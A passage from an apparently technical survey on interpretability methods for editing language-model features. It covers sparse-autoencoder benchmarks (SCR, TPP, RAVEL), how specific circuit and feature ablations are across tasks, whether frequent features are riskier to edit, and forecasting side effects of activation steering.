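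They identified 67 features that influenced the classifier and inspected each by hand. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women, and set these to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so the ideal is about 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

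| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed after inspection | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

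Removing the features made the classifier much better at its intended task because it had been relying on gender. Average accuracy is not enough to judge the result, however. In the table, profession accuracy was the same whether features were chosen by inspection or with gender labels, but accuracy for the worst group was 13 points higher with inspection.

The neurons are a useful comparison but not a random control, because Marks and colleagues selected them for their effect on gender accuracy. A matched random control would remove 55 other, randomly chosen features. If gender accuracy then stayed near 87%, the choice of features would explain the result. General disruption is already an unlikely explanation, since it would not normally raise profession accuracy by 27 points.

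Biographies are an easy case because words such as "she" and "his" reveal gender directly. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment but edited only the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Profession accuracy rose from 59% to 86%, compared with 88% when they also edited the later layers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SAEs can separate concepts that a model has to work out from context. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) has since used the same test on three language models, again reporting profession, gender and worst-group accuracy.

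### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic score called spurious correlation removal (SCR). A language model takes over the human's job of judging which features are relevant, or a second classifier trained to predict gender selects the features directly. The score is

SCR = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

where each A is accuracy on the balanced test. A_biased is the biased classifier's accuracy before the edit, A_edited is its accuracy afterwards, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means that the edit didn't help, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. Applied to the SHIFT results, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86.

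Which information counts as unwanted can depend on the model. Karvonen and colleagues' biased classifier for Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on profession for the same two professions, so they removed profession features to improve its accuracy on gender. SCR still measures only how well an edit preserves one kind of information while removing another, so an edit could score 1 and damage everything else the model has learned.

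### Targeted probe perturbation

Karvonen and colleagues also introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which needs no biased data. They take texts from several classes, such as biographies from different professions, and train a separate linear probe to recognise each class. For each class, they remove the features that contribute most to its probe and measure every probe's accuracy. The results form a task-by-edit matrix, with probes as the tasks.

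To choose the features for nurses, for example, they calculate

contribution = (v·P)(a_nurse − a_other)

where v is the feature's direction, P is the probe's weight vector, and the two values of a are the feature's average activations on nurses and on everyone else. If v·P is 0.5 and the averages are 3 and 1, the contribution is 1. A feature that is equally active on both groups contributes 0, however strongly the probe reads it. This selects features that distinguish the class, but it doesn't check whether they distinguish other classes too, which is why the other probes need testing.

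In the version used by *SAEBench*, and with accuracy drops counted as positive,

TPP = mean drop on targets − mean drop on other classes

In the example matrix, the target drops average 40 points and the other six entries average about 11.2, so TPP is about 28.8. This looks like reasonable separation, although edit B alone scores −8.5. Karvonen and colleagues' original formula uses maxima instead of means, which gives 60 − 55 = 5 here. That score reflects the problem with edit B but not how narrow the other two edits are.

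*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) points out that stronger edits also get higher TPP scores, because TPP is a difference. If edit A were a tenth as strong and caused drops of 6, 0.4 and 0.1, its difference would fall from 57.5 to 5.75, although its ratio would still be 24. Comparing two methods by TPP therefore requires edits that harm their targets equally.

A more basic limitation for audits is that Karvonen and colleagues apply the probes directly to the SAE's output. No later layers run between the edit and the measurement, so TPP can't detect whether attention spreads the damage or other components compensate for it. It shows whether the information for different classes is separable at one layer. An auditor still has to run the whole model to learn how the edit affects its behaviour.

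### RAVEL

RAVEL, a benchmark that SAEBench also includes, tests the whole model. It measures whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing its other facts. The entities include cities, with attributes such as country, language and continent.

Suppose a model is answering questions about Paris, and a researcher replaces the values of selected features with their values from a prompt about Tokyo. If those features represent only the country, the model should now say that Paris is in Japan, but it should still say that people there speak French. RAVEL's cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, and its isolation score measures how often the other attribute stays the same. The disentanglement score is the mean of the two.

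An auditor should look at both the cause and isolation scores, not just the combined score. An edit that did nothing would get 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, for a combined score of 0.5. An edit that changed every attribute could get the same combined score, with 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. The result also depends on which attributes the test pairs. Without a question about Paris's population, for example, the test could not detect damage to that fact.

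### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether SCR, TPP and several other scores can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. In one test, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. When TPP removed 50 features per class, its scores averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Chanin calculated that the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, which is almost as large as the average score.

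Chanin then tracked the scores during SAE training. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP fell, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 features.

The third test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could compare each SAE with the true features. At the standard setting, TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. SCR's correlation was higher, at 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends against using either score to evaluate SAEs.

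Karvonen and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with both scores rising on average during training. One difference is that they had a language model filter out features unrelated to the concept. They found that without that filter, even a randomly initialised SAE did fairly well on TPP. They suggest this was because about 9,000 of its features were active at once. Selecting the top features from such an SAE may produce a large edit without isolating any concept.

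Chanin's results are about ranking SAEs, whereas an auditor wants to know what one particular edit does. The accuracy drops used to compute a TPP score can still help with that if the auditor repeats the test with new seeds and reports the drops individually.

RAVEL's combined score was far more stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.001 over the five runs. But its two parts, cause and isolation, had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Since the combined score is the mean of the two parts, they must have moved in almost exactly opposite directions. Runs that changed the target more often preserved the other attributes less well, so the combined score barely changed.

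## How far features are shared between tasks

A matrix of edits and tasks can also show how often a feature that matters for one task matters for others. If sharing is rare, an auditor can expect most edits to affect little beyond their target task and look for exceptions, but if it is common, edits will normally damage other tasks. Published experiments have found both patterns. In some, removing the parts of a model that one task depends on hurt unrelated tasks just as much. In others, removing most of a capability barely affected anything else.

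### Overlap and matched controls

Hoang and colleagues looked for shared features in four tasks that Gemma 2 2B must work out from its prompt. In the copying task, the prompt contains a random sequence of words followed by a target word, and later repeats the sequence. The model must then supply the target. In the labelling task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, so a passage containing "produce" and "smell" might get the label "find". The other two tasks are applying made-up rules and translating words.

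One study built 50,000 examples of each task and kept the features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of them, across nearly all prompt templates. In one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE), this gave five features for copying and nine for labelling. The overlap, which is the number of shared features divided by the number in either set, was 0.40, which means that four of the ten distinct features were shared. In another type of SAE, no two tasks had an overlap above 0.13, so the amount of apparent sharing depends on the type of SAE.

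None of these features appeared among the thousands that RAVEL selected for a city's country. That is weaker evidence that the tasks use separate features than it seems, because the two selection methods favor different features. RAVEL swaps feature values between cities, so a feature with the same value on every prompt would have no effect in those swaps, even if the model depended on it heavily.

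A feature can also be active on two tasks but matter to only one, so measuring overlap has to be followed by ablation. Removing the nine labelling features described earlier cut labelling accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched controls left it at 93.6%. The nine features are clearly important for labelling, but these figures don't show whether they matter to other tasks. The invented example below illustrates this gap, with drops in accuracy given in percentage points.

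| Features removed | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for task A | 80 | 75 |
| Matched control | 6 | 5 |

Removing the selected features does 80 points of damage to task A, compared with 6 for the control, so removing that many active features doesn't by itself explain the damage. But the same edit also does 75 points of damage to task B, compared with 5 for the control. A researcher who tested only task A would miss this. To show that the damage is specific to task A, the researcher needs to compare the two tasks, ideally after subtracting the control's effect from each. Here, the difference is (80 − 6) − (75 − 5) = 4 points.

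Removing the nine labelling features seems likely to damage copying somewhat, because four of them are also among the five copying features. Removing all five copying features lowered copying accuracy from 100% to 65.1%, but the one that is not a labelling feature may account for much of that drop. Only running the copying task without the labelling features would show how much damage their removal does.

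### Removing other tasks' circuits

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this kind of cross-task test on a larger scale. They studied circuits, the sets of parts inside a model that are responsible for a behaviour. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name-completion task described earlier, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard science questions from the ARC benchmark. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 4 billion parameters.

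To find a task's circuit, the researchers took 1,000 examples and paired each prompt with a slightly altered one that had a different answer. A part of the model scored highly if its activation differed between the two prompts and that difference strongly affected the correct answer. Removing every part separately would take too long, so they estimated these effects from gradients, using two attribution methods called EAP-IG and RelP. The top 10% of parts formed the circuit for each example, and the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits formed the circuit for the task.

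They then set each task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. Their specificity gap is a task's accuracy drop when its own circuit is removed, minus its average drop when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed. They ran the experiment once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The third column of the table gives the median share of an example's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit.

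| Parts | Attribution method | Share that recurs | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Li and Subramani found that when circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. Replacing activations with their means instead of zero did not remove the contrast.

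The result for heads and blocks is weaker evidence of reuse than it appears, because the edits removed so many MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks and about 29 attention heads. The circuits for the other five tasks each contain about 16 to 21 of the blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks. A language model that has lost most of its MLP blocks can't be expected to do anything well, so the near-zero gap mainly shows that every task needs them. Two tasks could use entirely different features within a block and still both fail when it is removed.

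The RelP circuits contain fewer MLP blocks, but they are also weak evidence, because removing them did little more damage than removing random sets with the same number of heads and blocks. The extra drop was only 11% of the original accuracy, which left little that could be specific to a task. The two methods also selected different parts for the same task. Their circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

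Li and Subramani also took the parts that appeared in every example's circuit and separated those shared by two tasks from those exclusive to one. Removing the parts exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks, as expected of a specific circuit. For every other task, removing the shared parts did the most damage, and removing the exclusive parts hurt other tasks about as much as their own task, or more.

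Some of the shared parts are clearly general-purpose. Seventeen parts of Llama 3.2 3B (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads gave the beginning-of-text marker 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. Such a head can be necessary for addition even if it does nothing related to numbers.

### The same test with SAE features

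In an appendix, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features at each of the 26 layers and kept the reconstruction errors. The features were about as specific as neurons, with an average gap of 28.3% of a task's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and blocks. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

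That average understates how well the features separated some tasks. It includes logic and name completion, which had no gap because removing their own circuits barely affected them. The average gap for the other four tasks was about 42%. Addition lost all its accuracy without its own circuit, and the colour and science questions lost 55% to 72% of theirs.

But the same four tasks also lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's circuit was missing. An auditor would reject an edit that did this to a retained task, even though the specificity gap between target and retained tasks is large. The other differences discussed earlier can also look good when the damage is unacceptable.

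This damage may not come from shared features, because removing a few hundred features could disrupt a task that uses none of them. The reported ranges for random sets of features provide a rough check. For the colour and science questions, removing a random set as large as the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by at most about 15%. Removing other tasks' circuits reduced it more, which suggests that some of their features matter to several tasks. For addition, removing a random set reduced accuracy by between 25% and 43%, about as much as removing other tasks' circuits did, so the losses on addition may be only general disruption.

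In the name-completion task, removing the 256 features in the circuit left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani removed the top 10% of features for each example separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, so the probability fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the features common to all examples encode the sentence template, while those that pick out the name differ from example to example. Editing a fixed list of features could therefore appear harmless to a task because the list omits most of the features the model uses for that task.

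Only one model had a suitable public set of SAEs, and none of the tasks required several steps or a long answer. The appendix is therefore limited evidence about how far features are shared in larger models or more realistic tasks.

### Robot tasks with steps in common

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) directly compared the damage to two tasks. They studied OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In simulation, they marked key moments in the arm's path, grouped similar moments from repeated attempts at the same task, and scored each SAE feature by how distinctly its activation changed at those moments.

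For each model, they sampled 30 of these groups and took the highest-scoring feature from each. They suppressed each feature while the robot performed the task the group came from, and again while it performed a different task. They ran each task from 15 starting positions, and ran the unedited model from the same positions for comparison.

In OpenVLA, zeroing the features lowered the success rate by 17.8 percentage points on the original tasks and by 17.3 on other tasks. The difference was −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to 6.0. A negative difference means more harm to the original tasks. In π0.5, completely removing a leading feature usually made the robot fail altogether, so each feature was reduced to 70% of its activation instead. Success fell by 24.0 points on the original tasks and by 26.9 on the others, a difference of 2.9 points with an interval from −1.6 to 7.3.

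Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these features are used in steps the tasks share, such as reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing. This is plausible, and their selection method makes it more likely, since a feature that changes when the gripper closes on a pot may well respond to any grasp. As with the tower feature, the examples used to find a feature give little evidence of which other tasks depend on it. A more direct test would include a task that skips one of the steps, such as turning on a stove, which doesn't involve carrying an object.

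Two tasks could also suffer equally because removing a feature disrupts the network in general. In a broader experiment on OpenVLA, removing the leading features lowered success by 19.2 points, while removing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This is evidence against general disruption, although the random features may have been less active. The evidence is weaker for π0.5. In a separate test at a later layer, suppressing a selected feature lowered success from 99% to 77%. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction lowered it to 89%, so nearly half of the first drop didn't depend on choosing the right feature.

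A few of the 30 features could also be specific to their original task without this showing in the average, if removing others happened to do more harm on other tasks. The interval for OpenVLA even includes an average drop almost 7 points larger on the original tasks than on other tasks, which would be a sizeable part of a 17.8-point drop.

### Cases of good separation

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found groups of features that they could remove with little effect on other knowledge. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and recorded the five most active SAE features at each token and layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. The linked features formed modules, including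 one that represented China and another that represented the idea of a capital city.

Removing the China module made the model name other countries' capitals when asked for China's. The model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% before the edit, and its most likely answer afterwards was "Madrid". Removing the China module and strengthening the Nigeria one made the model answer as if the question had been about Nigeria. Such swaps between countries worked 96% of the time.

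Deng and colleagues also built modules for translating words and for changing verbs, for example into the past tense, and then measured accuracy on all three tasks. The model had answered every question correctly before the edits. The comparisons within a task leave out questions that overlap with the removed module.

| Modules removed | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
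| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The result for country facts under their own modules is the most impressive, because it covers facts closely related to the removed knowledge. The verb modules clearly failed, lowering accuracy on country facts to 73% even though verbs have little to do with currencies or capitals. They also worked poorly for their intended purpose, as attempts to swap one verb for another succeeded only 48% of the time.

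The edits replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions, so some of the damage could come from reconstruction error. That error is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the rows, because the country edits used the same procedure. The tests were small, with 30 country facts, 33 translations and 40 verb changes.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, 2026) found good separation between tasks using attention heads, which are much larger units than features. They switched off random groups of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed. Because the regression assumes that only a few heads matter, they needed at most a few hundred runs of the model to find them, rather than the thousands needed to test heads one at a time.

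They then removed the five attention heads most important to each capability in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 22.8 to 60.5 points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3. For writing short programs, the drop was 6.9 to 49.0 points, and the general average fell by at most 3.7. Results were similar for rhyming and swearing.

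In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the mathematics heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. GSM8K requires long written solutions, which a small disturbance can easily disrupt, but the arithmetic questions have short answers, so the drop on both suggests that these heads contribute to calculation itself.

### Why the results disagree

The size of the unit explains part of the disagreement. Li and Subramani found that neurons and features were much more task-specific than whole blocks, as one would expect if a block contains features for many tasks. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) argue that one module can serve several capabilities and that one capability can extend over many modules, so they train small weight changes across many layers instead of removing whole modules.

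But large units such as attention heads can also be specific. In Llama 3.2 3B, which both studies included, Bair and colleagues removed five of the 672 attention heads, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.8 points and the general average by 1.3. Li and Subramani's addition circuit for the same model included every MLP block. The share of the model that an edit removes therefore matters, as well as the size of each unit. When Li and Subramani reduced their circuits from the top 10% of parts to the top 1%, even the heads and blocks for addition became specific in most models. When they enlarged the neuron circuits to the top 30%, the specificity gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

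Both studies that found good separation also excluded shared parts before testing. Deng and colleagues dropped every feature that was active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text. In preliminary experiments, removing such features had made the model's output incoherent. Bair and colleagues set aside what they call universal heads, which matter for many tasks. Removing just one of these from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its mathematics score by 81.3 points, its programming score by 63.4 and its general average by 37.9. This filtering is sensible for making a narrow edit, but the results therefore show that separable parts exist, not that a typical part is separable.

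Overlap also depends on how closely related the tasks are. Among the neuron circuits, the two sets of science questions had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19. A shared format can also increase overlap. The colour and science questions have different subjects, but both are multiple-choice, and their RelP circuits of heads and blocks had overlaps of 0.46 to 0.86. The robot tasks shared both their setting and their movements, so they were a hard test of specificity.

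Relatedness doesn't fully explain which tasks are damaged, though. Removing the modules for one country left answers about other countries intact, while removing the verb modules damaged knowledge of countries. One possible reason is that Deng and colleagues had to combine several groups of features to represent each verb or transformation, which made those edits broader. A shared subject is therefore only a rough guide to where damage will appear, and an auditor should also consider whether two tasks use the same steps or question format.

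The choice of retained tests can determine whether an audit finds damage. Bair and colleagues used the WMDP benchmark to look for heads specific to hazardous knowledge in the two smallest Llama models, but the heads they found affected all three WMDP subjects (biology, chemistry and cybersecurity). Removing one of these heads reduced accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU to about 25%, the level of guessing, but hardly changed the average score on the other three general benchmarks.

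The edit would look like a precise removal of hazardous knowledge on those three benchmarks, but like severe damage to general knowledge on MMLU. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head supports answering knowledge questions in a particular multiple-choice format. If so, both conclusions are wrong. The other three benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so the format must be narrower, perhaps involving how the test presents or scores the options. Bair and colleagues found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model. To check for this problem, an auditor can ask the same target and retained questions again but require written answers. If the model can still answer them, the edit has removed its ability to handle the test format and left the knowledge in place.

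## Whether frequent features are riskier to edit

Testing every candidate feature on every retained task takes a lot of compute, whereas counting how often a feature fires takes a single pass over some text. Some researchers therefore treat frequent features as risky and avoid editing them. Farrell and colleagues discarded any feature active on more than about 1% of Wikipedia tokens, and Deng and colleagues applied the same limit using a different collection of text.

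The rule that frequent features are riskier to edit rests on two assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that a feature common in general text is also common in the retained tasks. The second is that removing a common feature does at least as much harm per firing as removing a rare one.

### Exposure and cost per firing

For zero ablation, the damage on a retain set is the product of two numbers. The exposure, p, is the share of retained tokens on which the feature fires. The cost per firing, c, is the total loss that the edit adds across the retained text, divided by the number of firings. The average damage per token is then

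D = p × c

This is true by definition, as long as c includes harm that attention carries to later tokens. The table compares two invented features and gives the added loss in nats (natural-log units).

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 0.1% |
| Mean cost per firing | 0.01 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Average damage per token | 0.002 nats | 0.0005 nats |
| Firings in a million tokens | 200,000 | 1,000 |
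| Drop in the correct token's probability, if the whole cost falls on one token | 1% | 39% |

Removing the common feature does four times as much damage on average, but no single prediction gets much worse. The damage from removing the rare feature can be concentrated in one task. Suppose its 1,000 firings all come from a retained task that makes up 5,000 of the million tokens. The feature then fires on 20% of that task's tokens, and removing it adds an average of 0.1 nats per token there. That is 50 times the damage the task would suffer from removing the common feature, if the common feature fires evenly across tasks. For anyone who relies on that task, removing the rare feature is therefore the worse edit, even though it does less damage on average overall.

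Exposure depends on the edit as well as the feature. Steering, projection and clamping at every token all change the activation even where the feature is inactive, so exposure is close to 100% for every feature, however often it fires.

An auditor also has to decide whether to measure a feature's frequency by tokens or by whole inputs. If a feature fired independently on 0.1% of tokens, about 10% of 100-token questions would contain at least one firing. In real text, firings tend to cluster, which lowers that share. A feature that fires once in every 1,000-token document has the same token frequency, but removing it could affect every document.

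### Common but unimportant, rare but needed

Frequency on general text can be a poor estimate of exposure. A feature for chemical formulas might fire on 0.1% of the tokens in web text but 30% of the tokens in a chemistry exam. The auditor should therefore measure exposure separately on each retained task.

A feature is reused if several tasks get worse without it, and its frequency can't establish that. In the labelling task that Hoang and colleagues studied, removing control features matched for frequency and strength did far less damage than removing the selected features. So a feature can be common on a task without mattering much to it.

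In a larger comparison, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimated how much each feature affects the output of Gemma 2 2B by multiplying its activation by a gradient and averaging the size of the result over 200 prompts. The activation is zero wherever the feature is silent, so this average reflects both how often the feature fires and how much it affects the output when it does. As the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to about a million features, the number that fired on more than 0.01% of tokens rose from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold rose only from 328 to 1,427.

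The threshold was arbitrary, so the difference in growth is more informative than the counts. The estimates covered only the last token of each prompt and had a correlation of only 0.36 with the effects of actual zero ablation. Still, most of the extra features in the larger dictionaries fired but had little estimated effect.

A rare feature can also have a large effect. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied extremely large activation values that language models produce at a few tokens, often the first. In the middle layers of their ten models, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE tends to rebuild that direction from several features that point only partly along it. These features made up about 1% of each dictionary's live features but accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total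 ablation damage. In Llama models, these features fire almost only on the marker that begins each text. They are rare per token, but every retained task contains that marker.

Much of this damage occurs because features partly cancel each other, and removing one leaves part of another's contribution uncancelled. Suppose two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) are both active with value 5. Together they contribute (6, 0), because their second components cancel. Removing the first feature leaves (3, −4), so the activation loses half its value along the first axis and gains −4 along the second. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

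The damage per firing from editing a feature depends partly on the SAE's dictionary. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A list of risky features made with one SAE may therefore be of little use with another, although editing those features does real damage.

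### What very frequent features do

The main argument for caution is that very frequent features seem to represent something the model uses. Researchers had suspected that these features were a by-product of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), using "dense" features, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens.

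Researchers took the dense features of an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions these features span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as before. Both results held for two dictionary sizes. The dense features therefore reflect a signal already in the model, not one created by the SAE.

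Sun and colleagues then looked for what these features do.

| Function | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Position | The reading along the feature's direction changes with distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence |
| Content words | The feature fires mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs |
| Current topic | Steering with the feature moves new text towards ideas on which it fired earlier in the same passage |
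| Uncertainty | Removing the direction changes how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities |
| Next letter | The feature raises or lowers the scores of many tokens with the same first letter |
| Main direction of variation | Two features together reconstruct most of the direction along which activations vary most |

Nearly any retained task could depend on some of these functions. For example, a model needs to track its position in a sentence to predict a full stop. The finding fits Deng and colleagues' observation that removing features active on more than 1% of tokens made the output incoherent.

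But a feature can represent something real without its removal doing much damage. Among the features that Sun and colleagues linked to uncertainty, one had a disproportionate effect and some had almost none. Features with similar functions can also fire at very different frequencies. A feature for next tokens beginning with R fired on 16% of tokens, while one that favors tokens beginning with "br" fired on 0.6%. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse ones.

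Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. SAE activations usually can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Zero-ablating one feature removes only the positive or only the negative part of the signal. An auditor who plans to edit a dense feature should look for its opposite first, because removing one is a different edit from removing both.

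### Does frequency predict the cost?

In the steering experiment described earlier, Duan also compared frequency with other statistics available before an edit. For each model, Duan fitted a regression on some of the features and used it to predict the side effects of steering with the others. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of later features that moved. A value of 0 means the predicted ranking was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

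| Model | Frequency alone | Geometry alone | Direct output effect alone | All except activation strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Geometry here means the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and how close other features' directions are. The direct output effect is how strongly the feature's direction would change the scores of possible next tokens if later layers did not alter its effect. The full set also includes co-activation, or how many other features tend to fire at the same time. Co-activation alone was a weak predictor, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.20 in the first three models, so the improvement over frequency came mainly from the other statistics.

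When Duan used a larger dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, however, frequency predicted one measure of movement in later features almost as well as the best single predictor, the feature's average activation. Their correlations with that measure were 0.37 and 0.39, respectively.

These results don't refute the rule, because the experiment held exposure constant. Duan added the same multiple of a feature's direction at the last token of every text, whether or not the feature was active there, so a feature that fires on 10% of tokens received no more edits than one that fires on 0.1%. Duan also excluded features that almost never or almost always fire, and the average frequency in each model was between 0.9% and 1.7%, so the experiment included few of the dense features for which the rule matters most. It shows that frequency is a poor guide to the harm from an edit of fixed size, but total damage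 also depends on exposure.

Noël used zero ablation instead and found that, after controlling for the size of the edit, a feature's frequency did not predict its effect in either a trained or an untrained SAE. But Noël measured the effect at tokens where the feature was strongly active, so the measured effect also doesn't reflect how often the feature fires.

Zero ablation makes a larger edit when it removes a more frequent feature, so accounting for edit size also hides a difference that an auditor needs to know about. If the model is equally sensitive to both edits and the effect grows in proportion to size, the fourfold gap in edit size reported earlier means that removing one of the most frequent features has about four times the effect per firing of removing one of the rarest. Part of this gap may come from measuring at the strongest activations, since a feature that fires more often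 has more chances to reach a high value. Even so, Noël's data give the rule some support for zero ablation, because removing the most frequent features makes larger edits and makes them more often.

Frequency is still a weak basis for choosing between individual features because their effects vary so much. In nine SAEs, Noël found that the most influential 5% of a sample of 300 features accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect. The largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median. A feature that does 100 times the median damage each time it fires does as much total damage as a median feature that fires 100 times as often.

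### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Changes in later features may not affect what a user sees. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, instead measured changes in 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. For each behaviour, they took the difference between the average activations on prompts that express it and prompts that suppress it, and steered along that direction at every token. These directions aren't SAE features, but the experiment addresses the same problem of predicting side effects.

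They kept the 47 to 52 directions per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. They used each direction to generate answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each direction and behaviour, they calculated the slope of the score against steering strength and entered it in a matrix like the task-by-edit matrix described earlier.

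Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The number of side effects varied between steered behaviours. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine. Every direction acted on every token, so this variation can't be explained by how often each direction was applied.

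Side effects were often asymmetric. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

This is possible because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction in which later layers read it. Suppose that steering towards A adds (1, 0) and steering towards B adds (0.6, 0.8), and that the model reads A along (1, −1) and B along (0.5, 1). Steering towards A then raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B changes A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The cosine similarity between the two steering directions is 0.6 in either order, so it can't predict both signs. In Ong and colleagues' data, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.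 A low similarity to the refusal direction wasn't evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

Their own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. They trained a linear map to predict activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, which plays the role of the gradient in the earlier straight-line estimate. They also trained a probe at the later layer to recognise each behaviour. If W is the map, v the steering direction and r the probe for another behaviour, the forecast is

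predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

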